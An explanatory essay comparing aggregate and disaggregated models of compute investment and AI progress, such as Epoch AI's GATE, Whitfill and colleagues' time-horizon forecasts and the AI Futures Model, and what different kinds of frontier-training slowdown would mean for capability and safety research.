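# Aggregate and disaggregated models of compute investment and AI progress

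## Compute, its uses, and the ways of slowing frontier training

Compute is the processing work that AI chips do, measured in arithmetic operations called floating-point operations (FLOP). The term also refers to the chips and data centres that supply it. Companies need compute to train AI models and to run them for users. Those at the frontier, which build the most capable models, use large and fast-growing amounts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

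Models of AI progress treat compute in one of two ways. An aggregate model derives progress from a single quantity of compute, such as a company's yearly spending. A disaggregated model tracks at least two kinds of compute or capital separately, such as compute for training and for customer service, or chips and buildings, and lets them change at different rates. The choice hardly matters while everything grows at the same rate, because any one part is then a fair proxy for the rest. It starts to matter when someone slows the training of frontier models and leaves other work running, because the parts then diverge. An aggregate model can still get the path of capability right in that case, but it can't show what happens to safety research, the work that aims to make models less likely to cause harm.

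### Stock and flow

A company's compute is both a stock, the chips it has installed, and a flow, the operations those chips perform in a month. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI investment and the wider economy affect each other, uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its benchmark, which costs about $30,000 and can perform around 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> a year. A hundred thousand of them would cost about $3 billion, excluding buildings, power and networking, and could perform at most 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations a month. Real workloads achieve much less. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that the main stage of training reaches 15 to 35 percent of the peak on a chip of similar speed.

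The stock of chips and the flow of computation it provides behave differently in a slowdown. If chips sit idle in March, the computation they could have done that month is lost, but the chips can still be used in April. Chips do wear out and go out of date, which *GATE* accounts for by subtracting about 30 percent of the stock each year. At that rate, a company has to replace almost a third of its chips every year to keep its stock from shrinking. Computation can also produce other stocks, such as trained models, experimental results and safety knowledge. This creates a loophole in a ban on training, because a company could generate training data during the ban and use it afterwards. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, acknowledges this loophole.

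Money is a third measure, and it doesn't match the other two exactly. Denain and Wu point out that experiments leave chips idle more often than big training runs do (because of failed jobs, debugging, and waiting between runs), so a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on training. A model's results also depend on whose compute it counts. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a freeze on those five would leave most of it unaffected.

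### What a frontier company does with its compute

The best-known use of compute is the final training run, which produces a model that the company will release or use internally. The run is a fixed cost because, once it has produced the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), the company can copy them as often as it likes.

Before the final training run, researchers test new methods in smaller runs to see which are worth including. Denain and Wu also count generating synthetic training data and training unreleased models as exploration. At the three companies they examined, exploration took more of the research budget than the final runs did.

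A newer use of compute is running AI research agents, copies of the company's own models that write code and carry out experiments. This is inference, meaning the running of a finished model, but it produces research. The agents themselves may need less compute than their experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written to support a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that the leading company will use only 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run agents and 35 percent for the experiments they order. A company could therefore have plenty of artificial researchers but too few chips to test their ideas, so a model of compute investment might treat agents and experiments separately.

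Safety research covers alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and testing. Some of this research needs few chips, but some needs many, either in advance, for experiments on how models learn and misbehave, or continuously, to monitor models in use.

The last use of compute is serving customers, which is also inference. Every answer costs money to produce and brings in revenue that helps pay for the next chips.

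These uses of compute overlap. Running a model for longer on a hard problem can partly make up for training it less. At the cautious end of the range in *GATE*, a hundredfold increase in inference is equivalent to a tenfold larger training run. This substitution stops working after a few factors of ten, but it still lets a company that trains nothing new get somewhat better results from its existing model. Safety and capability research are also hard to separate, and the AI Futures Project expects most projects to be a mixture. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its stock-market prospectus, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). This favours modelling compute as a single total, at least until some rule or shortage ties particular chips to particular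 jobs.

### From compute to progress

To get from compute to progress, a model needs a production function, a rule that gives the amount of output for any amounts of the inputs. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses this one for a frontier company:

$$\dot{F} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

The left side is the speed at which capability, $F$, rises. $K$ is the company's total compute and $x$ is the share that goes to capability research, so $xK$ is the compute used for that research. The term $\phi(F)$ allows for models that help with research, so that the same compute produces faster progress as models improve.

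The exponent $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. Gan sets it at 0.5, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research.

When there are two or more inputs, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace another. If it is below 1, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck. For example, if researchers and compute start out equally important and the elasticity is 0.5, doubling compute raises output by only a third, and even unlimited compute could at most double it. At an elasticity of 1, there would be no such ceiling.

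Gan's equation cannot represent a bottleneck of this kind inside capability research, because training and experiments enter together as $xK$. It does separate capability research from safety research and from serving customers. A model can therefore be disaggregated in one place and aggregate in another, and to capture the effect of a slowdown it must separate the uses of compute that the slowdown restricts from those it doesn't.

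These models usually measure capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency is the amount of capability that a unit of training compute yields with the methods known at the time. If a company trains on four times the compute with methods twice as efficient, its effective compute rises eightfold. *GATE* instead multiplies the whole stock of compute by software efficiency, then divides the result between training and inference. Better software raises the value of every chip already installed, but a company has to buy better chips to benefit from them.

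The studies behind *GATE* found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, a company whose training budget was frozen in a slowdown would still double its effective compute every 9 to 16 months. But the rate might not hold, because the experiments that find better methods also run on chips. *GATE* also acknowledges that a single multiplier is a crude summary of many unrelated inventions, some of which help only at large scale.

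### Four kinds of slowdown

"Slowing frontier training" can mean at least four different things.

- (a) Compute freeze: total compute stops growing. The company replaces worn-out chips and adds none, so one use can expand only if another contracts.
- (b) Research cut: the company gives less compute to research, capability and safety alike, and no rule settles what happens to the remainder. It might serve more customers, rent the chips out or let them sit.
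- (c) Reallocation: a rule moves compute from capability research to safety research, to customers or to both.
- (d) Pause: capability research stops for a time and then resumes.

If the company keeps adding chips during a pause, it builds up an overhang, unused potential that allows faster progress afterwards. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so after a year's pause the company would have four times the compute it had when it stopped. At an elasticity of 0.5, its research would restart at twice its previous speed.

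A small calculation shows how much the four ways of slowing frontier training can differ. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, divided as Gan assumes for illustration: 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. Its total compute quadruples in a year unless there is a freeze. The research cut is arbitrarily set at half. The reallocation reserves at least 70 percent of compute for customers and at least 25 percent for safety, as in the AI Futures Project's example. The pause is still in force at the end of the year.

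| Compute after one year | Total | Capability research | Safety research | Customers and other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 400 | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| (a) Compute freeze | 100 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| (b) Research cut | 400 | 100 | 10 | 290 |
| (c) Reallocation | 400 | 20 | 100 | 280 |
| (d) Pause, freed compute to safety | 400 | 0 | 220 | 180 |
| (d) Pause, all compute to customers | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |

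An aggregate model shows 400 units of total compute in every row except the freeze, although the amount for safety research ranges from 0 to 220. Both versions of the pause give capability research the same amount of compute, but one gives safety research the least and the other the most.

Those figures of 400 depend on Gan's assumption that compute grows at the same rate under every rule. A company that has stopped training new models might well order fewer chips, or face pressure from its investors to do so.

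Progress in safety also depends on more than the compute given to safety research. Gan assumes that half of a company's usual safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because staff learn by studying the models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of compute. Moving all capability compute into safety then multiplies that share by 11 but makes learning only 2.16 times as fast. Using all compute to serve customers halves the usual speed. Because the equation includes only safety research's share, it implies that a compute freeze would not change the pace of safety learning, even though safety research would have a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have had. That seems too optimistic for any safety work that needs large experiments. Gan presents the numbers as illustrative, and nobody has measured how much protection a given amount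 of safety research provides.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 people who work at the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, company leaders including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said they would support managing the pace. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic later disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

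The Institute for Progress wants pacing to move chips and talent towards customers or towards making AI research safer, but it doesn't say which should get them. The disagreement starts with that choice, because slowing frontier training could affect safety research in different ways. It could reduce safety research if that work is funded from the same budget and the budget shrinks, or if customers take all the freed resources. It could increase safety research if the freed chips go there and researchers can use them well. Or it could have little effect if the field is limited by people, ideas or the lack of stronger models to study.

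## The case for treating compute as one quantity

Outsiders can estimate a company's total spending on compute more easily than its split between training and experiments. Anyone who models the two separately therefore usually has to guess at least one of the figures. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use total research compute partly for this reason. They suspect that this is more accurate than starting from estimates of training compute and assuming that experiment compute grew at the same rate.

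A total also works well when its parts grow at the same rate. If training compute and experiment compute both grow 4x a year, the combined input grows 4x a year whether experiments account for 20 percent of progress or 80 percent, so the forecast is the same.

The last argument is that every extra parameter can introduce error. Green and Armstrong (2015) reviewed 32 papers that compared simple forecasting methods with complex ones, and found none in which the balance of evidence favoured complexity. In the 25 papers with quantitative comparisons, complexity raised forecast error by 27 percent on average. These results concern forecasts, though, and a slowdown is a policy that can change the pattern a forecast relies on.

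A model with few parameters can still produce a wide range of answers. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an example in 2026. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa simplified the AI Futures Project's model of when AI will automate AI research. His version has only eight parameters, according to METR, yet in most of its simulations AI efficiency rises by a factor of between a thousand and ten million by 2035.

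### From compute growth to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker want to predict METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Their starting point is that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while research compute, meaning training plus experiments, also seems to have grown at a constant rate. Their total excludes compute used to serve customers, so it covers only part of a company's chips.

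They then make two assumptions. The first is that the time horizon, $Y$, depends only on effective compute:

$$Y = G(AC)$$

$C$ is training compute, $A$ is software efficiency, and $G$ can be any smooth function. The second is a standard equation from growth economics for how research produces ideas:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

$E$ is experiment compute. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much running more experiments speeds up progress, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

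Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that software efficiency grows at a rate proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. When experiments expand, software improves faster, but the improvement itself makes the next gain harder, and eventually the two effects balance. Writing $g$ for a growth rate, the balance is at

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

At the current rate of compute growth, Whitfill and colleagues expect software progress to get halfway to this balance within months, so they ignore the adjustment period. The growth of the time horizon is then

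$$g_Y = \gamma\left(g_C + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of the total, both grow at the same rate as total research compute, $g_R$:

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_R$$

If $g_Y$ and $g_R$ were both constant over 2019–2025, $\gamma$ must have been constant too. If $\gamma$ stays constant, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth.

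These growth rates are logarithmic, so it helps to count doublings. Suppose compute grows 4x a year, or two doublings, and the time horizon doubles every four months. If compute growth slows to 2x a year, compute doubles half as often, so the time horizon doubles every eight months. Starting from 16 hours, it would reach 128 hours after two years instead of 1,024. The research cut in the previous section's table is a slowdown of the same size, because capability research doubles in a year instead of quadrupling.

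The example's four-month doubling time is shorter than the historical one. Whitfill and colleagues put $\gamma$ at about 0.454 and take a value of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ at OpenAI from earlier work. With those numbers, compute growth of 4x a year would double the time horizon every 6.8 months, which is close to the seven months METR measured. If the time horizon now doubles every four months while compute still grows 4x a year, each doubling of compute must increase the time horizon by more than it used to, and the equations don't explain why.

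The rule also works better for a mild slowdown than for a severe one. In a compute freeze, $g_R$ is zero, so the rule implies that the time horizon stops growing at once. Under the equation for $A$, however, researchers would still run the same number of experiments every month, so software efficiency would keep rising, though more and more slowly. In a pause, or a reallocation that cuts research compute below its starting level, the rule implies a shrinking time horizon, which makes no sense because the company can still use its old models.

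The set-up excludes a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve their own methods at an increasing rate on a fixed stock of chips. Only experiment compute enters the equation for software efficiency, so even a million highly capable AI researchers would add nothing without more chips for their experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and claim accuracy only until such an acceleration begins. Adding human researchers to the equation makes little difference. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth would slow growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

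### How good is the evidence?

If two series each grow at a constant rate, the ratio of their growth rates is constant too, whether or not one causes the other. OpenAI's staff also grew over these years. Because the inputs grew together, it is convenient to add them into one total but hard to tell which of them drove progress. The historical record alone therefore can't show what would happen if compute growth slowed and everything else continued as before.

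Whitfill, Snodin and Becker therefore looked for separate evidence that $\gamma$ is constant. They used two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but were trained with nearly the same methods, so $A$ is roughly fixed while $C$ varies. If $\gamma$ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families.

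The line was nearly straight. Across 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single shared slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. The line flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps partly because Meta trained all the Llama models on the same amount of text. The balance between model size and training data therefore differed between models, and that balance affects how efficiently a model uses its compute. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 94.9 percent.

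This is reasonable but limited support for one link in the argument, because the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and measured Llama's directly but less carefully than METR usually does. The comparison can't test the other link, that more experiments lead to better methods, because the methods are fixed within each family. That would be the most important assumption if a company slowed its training runs but kept experimenting.

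The same slope gives an estimate of software progress. Dividing the growth of the time horizon by $\gamma$ gives the growth of effective compute, and subtracting the growth of training compute leaves the growth of software efficiency, about 3.5x a year. An earlier estimate for language models, cited in *GATE*, was that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, equivalent to 2.8x a year. The new estimate includes improvements made after the main stage of training, but its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 2x to 37x a year.

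METR (2026) also warns that a 50 percent time horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI, since some are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. METR's way of averaging human completion times gives results about 20 percent lower than a simple average would, but this matters less here because the same percentage error every year doesn't change the growth rate.

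### What a compute slowdown would delay

To turn the rule into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025. They took spending from the company's non-profit tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted dollars into operations, with some guesswork about which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's own spending forecast, as reported by The Information in September 2025. After that, they assumed compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On these figures, compute growth stays near its historical pace until about 2028 and then slows.

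The model projects a 50 percent time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend simply continued. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than it would if the trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining doublings fall after the slowdown. The 80 percent time horizon is always shorter than the 50 percent one, so it needs more doublings to reach one month.

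The flattening at the top of the line would lengthen the delay. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed $\gamma$ to decline as compute grows, the curve fitted slightly better (97.2 percent), and the delay to a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven. If returns to training compute are falling, the main results are a lower bound on the delay.

They describe the scenario as primarily illustrative. It depends on one company's spending plans from 2025, which can change quickly. Their method for converting any path of compute to a path of time horizons is more likely to last, and they also released it as a web tool.

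### GATE: one stock of compute, divided in two

The amount of compute is an input to the OpenAI forecast, but *GATE* models the investment that determines it. *GATE* has a single worldwide stock of compute, covering chips, chip factories and data centres, and a separate stock of ordinary capital such as machinery and buildings. An imaginary planner decides each year how to divide the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, new compute, and research into better hardware and software, to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. The planner also divides the stock of compute between training and inference, which makes *GATE* an intermediate case between aggregate and disaggregated models.

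The stock of compute, $Q$, changes according to

$$\dot{Q} = I H - 0.3\,Q$$

where $I$ is investment in dollars, before the extra costs of rapid expansion, and $H$ is the computing power that a dollar buys. The last term is the annual loss of 30 percent to wear and obsolescence. Multiplying the stock by software efficiency, $S$, gives effective compute, which the planner splits between training, $D$, and running models, $R$:

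$$D + R \le QS, \qquad \dot{C}_T = D$$

$C_T$, the size of the largest training run, grows continuously in this model and largely determines which tasks AI can do. Past a threshold, the share of tasks that AI can automate rises linearly with the logarithm of $C_T$ until it reaches 100 percent. The compute used for inference determines how many "digital workers" are available for those tasks, so adding more of it mostly increases the amount of work that AI can do.

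The planner can't buy unlimited chips at the usual price. Let $x$ be the hardware added in a year, as a fraction of the existing stock. The cost per unit, relative to the usual price, is

$$\frac{(1+ax)^{\chi}-1}{\chi a x}$$

with default values of 2 years for $a$ and 4 for $\chi$. The first reflects how long chip factories take to build, and the second makes costs climb steeply when everyone tries to expand at once. Ordinary capital has a much gentler cost curve.

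| Added in a year, relative to existing stock | Cost per unit of compute | Cost per unit of ordinary capital |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 2.3x the usual price | 1.15x |
| 100 percent | 10x | 1.5x |
| 200 percent | 39x | 2x |

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, even with these costs, the planner's optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output and fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. The optimum is so high because workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, so it would be worth spending a great deal to make AI capable of all their work a few years sooner.

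Epoch AI doesn't fully accept the figure. Potlogea and Ho cut the returns that the planner expects from research by a factor of ten, to allow for benefits that go to competitors, but this barely changed initial investment. Adding a 50 percent chance that AI never automates more than 30 percent of tasks lowered it to about 15 percent of world output, still far above actual spending. They suggest other explanations for the gap, including fear of future regulation or taxes, uncertainty about robotics, and conformism among investors, but can't say which matters most. They also acknowledge that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see, but still treat the result as at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against AI's harms, which the planner ignores.

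That conclusion seems to give the model too much credit. With its default settings, GATE also has the world economy growing 23 percent a year in 2027, which Epoch AI, its developer, calls extremely unlikely. The announcement of *GATE* lists an immediate investment of 20 percent of world output among the model's unrealistic predictions. The model's planner can direct the whole world's savings and count every benefit, whereas a company has to raise money from investors and can charge for only part of the value it creates. Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional forecasts that are more reliable for general dynamics than for quantities, and warns that the solver sometimes fails to find the true optimum.

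For a slowdown, the equations are more useful than the headline number. Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE, praised its separate treatment of hardware and software gains. The separation matters in a compute freeze, because effective compute then grows only as fast as software efficiency:

$$\frac{\dot{S}}{S} = \theta\,S^{-0.32}\,B^{0.14}$$

Here $B$ is the software research budget, and $\theta$ is a constant that sets the initial growth rate at 70 percent a year. With a fixed budget and without GATE's ceiling on software efficiency, the first doubling would take about 13 months and the second about 17.

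The equation has the same form as the one Whitfill and colleagues use for software, but with money in place of experiment compute. In GATE, experiments don't use any of the stock of chips, so the planner could respond to a freeze by spending more on software research. The gain would be modest (a tenfold budget makes software improve 38 percent faster), but in Whitfill and colleagues' model extra money without extra chips would achieve nothing. Both models have a single total for compute, but they give different results for a freeze because only Whitfill and colleagues' model includes experiments in that total.

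GATE also lets users limit training alone by capping the largest training run, which leaves more compute for inference. More AI is then available for the tasks it can already do, and running it for longer slightly extends the range of tasks. Again, the model doesn't produce a software-only acceleration, at least as people usually imagine it. Potlogea and Ho explain that software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000 percent.

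### What this means for safety research

Neither model includes safety research, so neither has direct implications for it. Drawing any requires a further assumption, and the natural one in an aggregate model is that safety research keeps a fixed share of compute and so slows along with everything else.

A slowdown can still help on this assumption, because what matters may be how much safety research people have done by the time AI reaches a dangerous level, not by a particular date. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon reaches a given length when compute reaches a given size, however long that takes. Suppose AI reaches the dangerous level when compute has grown from 100 units to 1,600. At 4x a year this takes two years, and Gan's illustrative 5 percent share gives about 54 unit-years of safety research (one unit-year is one unit of compute running for a year). At 2x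 a year it takes four years and gives about 108 unit-years, though only about 22 of them come in the first two years.

Slower growth therefore means less safety research by any given date, but twice as much by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. The extra compute might not make AI safer, since some safety research may require studying more capable models. The calculation also assumes that safety research gets a fixed share of compute, which a reallocation or a pause would probably change.

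## The case for separating training, experiments and research labour

Researchers choose experiments and write the code for them, the experiments lead to better methods, and training uses those methods to produce a better model. If a company lost its experiment compute, it could still train larger models with the methods it had. If it lost its training compute instead, it would keep finding better methods but could make little use of them. Whitfill and colleagues' simplified rule doesn't distinguish between these two cases because it uses only the growth of total research compute.

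The inputs also grow at different speeds. The AI Futures Model estimates that experiment compute at a leading company grows about 3x a year and its human workforce about 2x. It projects that these rates will fall to about 2x and 1.5x by 2030 if nobody has built an AI that can do almost everything by then.

Leaving out an input can shift a forecast by about a year. The model behind the AI 2027 scenario treated labour as the only input to software progress. Its replacement, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), adds experiment compute. With typical settings, the predicted arrival of AI that outperforms a company's best coders moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Adding experiment compute accounts for about one year of that delay. The rest is due to a smaller boost from early automation, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and revised estimates of other quantities.

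### Davidson's model and its successor

The approach goes back to Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that full automation would need 10,000 times as much effective compute. In the median simulation, the effective compute of the largest training run grows by that much in three years, an average of about 22x a year.

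Davidson's model divides software and hardware research into many tasks. The speed of research depends on how many of these tasks AI can do, how much compute is available to run AI on them, and how much is available for experiments. Davidson estimated the compute needed for full automation by comparison with the human brain.

The AI Futures Model keeps the idea of partly automated research but bases its forecasts on trends in AI capabilities, originally measured by METR's time horizons. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model separates coding from research taste, the ability to choose good research directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results.

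### How the inputs combine

In the model, a company divides its research compute in fixed shares among training, experiments and AI coders. As AI improves, it can do more of the coding tasks, and its work adds to that of the human coders. Tasks that AI can't yet do limit the gains from automating the others, because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only one third. Extra coders also get in each other's way, so a hundred times as many coders produce about as much as the original number working ten times as fast.

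Coding labour, $L$, and experiment compute, $E$, then combine to give experiment throughput, $X$, the rate at which the company gets useful experiments done:

$$X = \left(\alpha\,(E^{0.65})^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,(L^{0.5})^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = -0.155$$

Both inputs equal 1 today, and $\alpha$ is the weight on compute. The exponents of 0.65 and 0.5 produce diminishing returns to each input. The value of $\rho$ corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, so coders and compute can replace each other fairly well for small changes but not for large ones. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.657 gives these results:

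| Change from today | Effect on experiment throughput |
|---|---|
| 10x the experiment compute | 2.6x |
| One tenth of the experiment compute | 0.36x |
| 100x the coding labour | 2.0x |
| Unlimited coding labour | 15x |

These match the developers' own round figures of 2.5x for ten times the compute, 2x for a hundred times the coding labour and a ceiling of 15x. Automating all coding would not by itself lift progress above that ceiling, because the company would still have to wait for its experiments to run.

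Research taste, $J$, multiplies throughput to give research effort, $R$, which improves software efficiency, $S$:

$$R = JX, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{1-\beta}R$$

The second equation has the same form as Whitfill and colleagues', and $\beta$ again measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. But research effort now includes people and AI as well as experiment compute. The original version of the model multiplies software efficiency by training compute, $C$, to get effective compute, $Z = CS$. Higher effective compute improves AI coders and research taste, which feed back into research effort.

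The model's structure is more detailed than the evidence supports. The 2.5x figure comes from interviews and surveys of AI researchers, and a later section compares it with independent evidence. The 15x ceiling is much less certain, with a 90 percent interval of about 2x to 200x. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the settings are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses. The model also omits the possibility that a company with a huge supply of AI labour could get around the bottleneck by choosing research that needs fewer experiments.

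### Acceleration without more chips

Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so the 15x ceiling doesn't apply to it. The developers estimated from a survey of researchers that replacing median taste with that of the very best people would make software progress 3.7 times as fast. AI could eventually go well beyond that.

Suppose each doubling of effective compute brings $m$ doublings of research taste. If training compute and experiment throughput are fixed, effective compute rises only with software efficiency $S$, which grows at a rate proportional to $S^{m-\beta}$. When $m$ is larger than $\beta$, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of $S$ takes less time than the last. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

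In 38 percent of the AI Futures Model's December 2025 simulations, improvements in research taste alone were enough to make each doubling of research speed take less time than the previous one. In the median case, each doubling would take 20 percent longer. A compute freeze might not prevent this acceleration in the AI Futures Model, while Whitfill and colleagues' equations exclude it.

Treating research labour as a single input limits what a model can forecast. METR's simplified model doesn't separate research taste from coding, so METR treats it as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of how fast progress will be afterwards. METR acknowledges that progress could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

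Research taste is also the part of the model with the least data behind it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), an update to the AI Futures Model, cites unpublished results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI systems for research taste. In these preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matches human experts on a set of tasks with checkable answers. Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how quickly AI taste improves in response, but these tasks may not measure the judgement needed to direct a large research programme.

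### Stopping the growth of compute

The developers have used the model to simulate slowdown (a), a freeze on compute for training and experiments. With settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, the results depend heavily on the starting date:

| Growth in compute stops | Automated Coder | From Automated Coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Early 2030 | 1.3 years |
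| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Stopping compute growth in 2027 delays the Automated Coder by about nine years, compared with about one year if growth stops in 2029. The second delay is shorter because the company would already have four to nine times the experiment compute it had in 2027, and would be only 1.2 years of normal progress away from the Automated Coder.

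Most of the delay follows from a short calculation. If ten times the experiment compute gives 2.5 times the research effort, growth of 2x to 3x a year in that compute raises effort by 1.3x to 1.55x a year. For labour, the developers assume that a hundred times as many people would triple research effort, which is a little more than the coding figure because it includes researchers who don't mainly write code. Workforce growth of 1.5x to 2x a year then raises effort by 1.1x to 1.2x. Taking 1.4x and 1.15x as typical values, the share of growth in research effort that comes from experiment compute is

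$$\frac{\log 1.4}{\log 1.4 + \log 1.15} \approx 0.7$$

A freeze therefore removes about 70 percent of the growth in research effort. It doesn't remove 70 percent of software progress straight away, because on the first day the company runs exactly as many experiments as it did the day before. The loss builds up as ideas get harder to find and the extra chips that would have compensated fail to arrive. If software growth starts in balance with the growth of research effort, then after $t$ years it will have fallen to this fraction of its original rate:

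$$\frac{0.3}{1-0.7\,e^{-0.3rt}}$$

Here $r$ is the original growth rate of research effort, about 0.48 a year in logarithmic terms. Software progress falls to 76 percent of its old rate after one year, 55 percent after three and 34 percent after twelve. Over the twelve years, it averages about half its old rate.

The other source of progress, growth in training compute, stops immediately. If it previously provided half of all progress, and the remaining half is itself halved, total progress falls to about a quarter of its earlier rate. The 3.2 years that remained at the start of 2027 become a little over 13, close to the full model's result.

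The same calculation matches the full model less well for 2029, stretching the last 1.2 years to about 3.5 rather than 2.2. This is probably because it ignores automation, which should matter much more by 2029. For 2027, the developers suspect that the calculation omits two effects that roughly cancel out. AI labour would soften the effect of the freeze, but more labour would also make experiment compute a tighter bottleneck.

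The dates now look less reliable than the reasoning. The Automated Coder's default date was already sensitive to how the developers extrapolated time horizons. In December 2025, assuming exponential growth instead of something faster would have delayed Kokotajlo's date by five years, to 2034. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead gave the most weight to another measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In their simplest version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x for the Automated Coder. At that rate, uplift would reach 20x in 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

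On that timetable, a freeze at the start of 2027 would begin about 17 months before the Automated Coder was due. That is much closer to the old 2029 case than to the old 2027 one, so the delay would probably be nearer to one year than nine. But the evidence on uplift is weak. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated 4x on average, which may well be too high.

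### Why a sudden cut needs different accounting

The formula $Z = CS$ multiplies two stocks. $C$ is all the training compute used so far, and $S$ is all the software progress made so far. This causes little trouble while both grow smoothly. But when a company suddenly loses most of its chips, the training compute it can use each month falls. That monthly compute is a flow, and losing part of it leaves both stocks unchanged.

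Suppose a company has accumulated 100 units of training compute at a software efficiency of 1 and has been adding 100 units a year. A rule cuts this to 10 units a year, and software efficiency still doubles over the next year. There are three ways to calculate the company's effective compute at the end of that year:

| Method | Calculation | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the stock of training compute tenfold | 10 × 2 | 20 |
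| Keep the stock and add the smaller flow | 110 × 2 | 220 |
| Apply software efficiency to new training only | 100 + 14 | 114 |

The first method overstates the slowdown because it implies that the company loses most of its capability, even though it still has its best model and can keep improving it. The second method understates the slowdown because it treats better training methods as if they had improved training runs that finished years ago. The company can benefit from a better training method only by training with it, and it now has a tenth as much compute for training.

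The third method avoids both errors. The 10 new units count for 14 because software efficiency averages 1.44 as it rises from 1 to 2. With $T$ for the training compute used per year, effective compute changes according to

$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = TS$$

The AI Futures Project adopted this approach in its August 2026 update, partly to predict the effects of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. It found that the change makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

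With training and experiments fixed, the growth rate of effective compute was previously proportional to $Z^{m-\beta}$ and is now proportional to $Z^{(m-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$. A taste-only singularity still requires $m$ to exceed $\beta$, but the acceleration is weaker because every improvement has to go through training before it can help with the next one.

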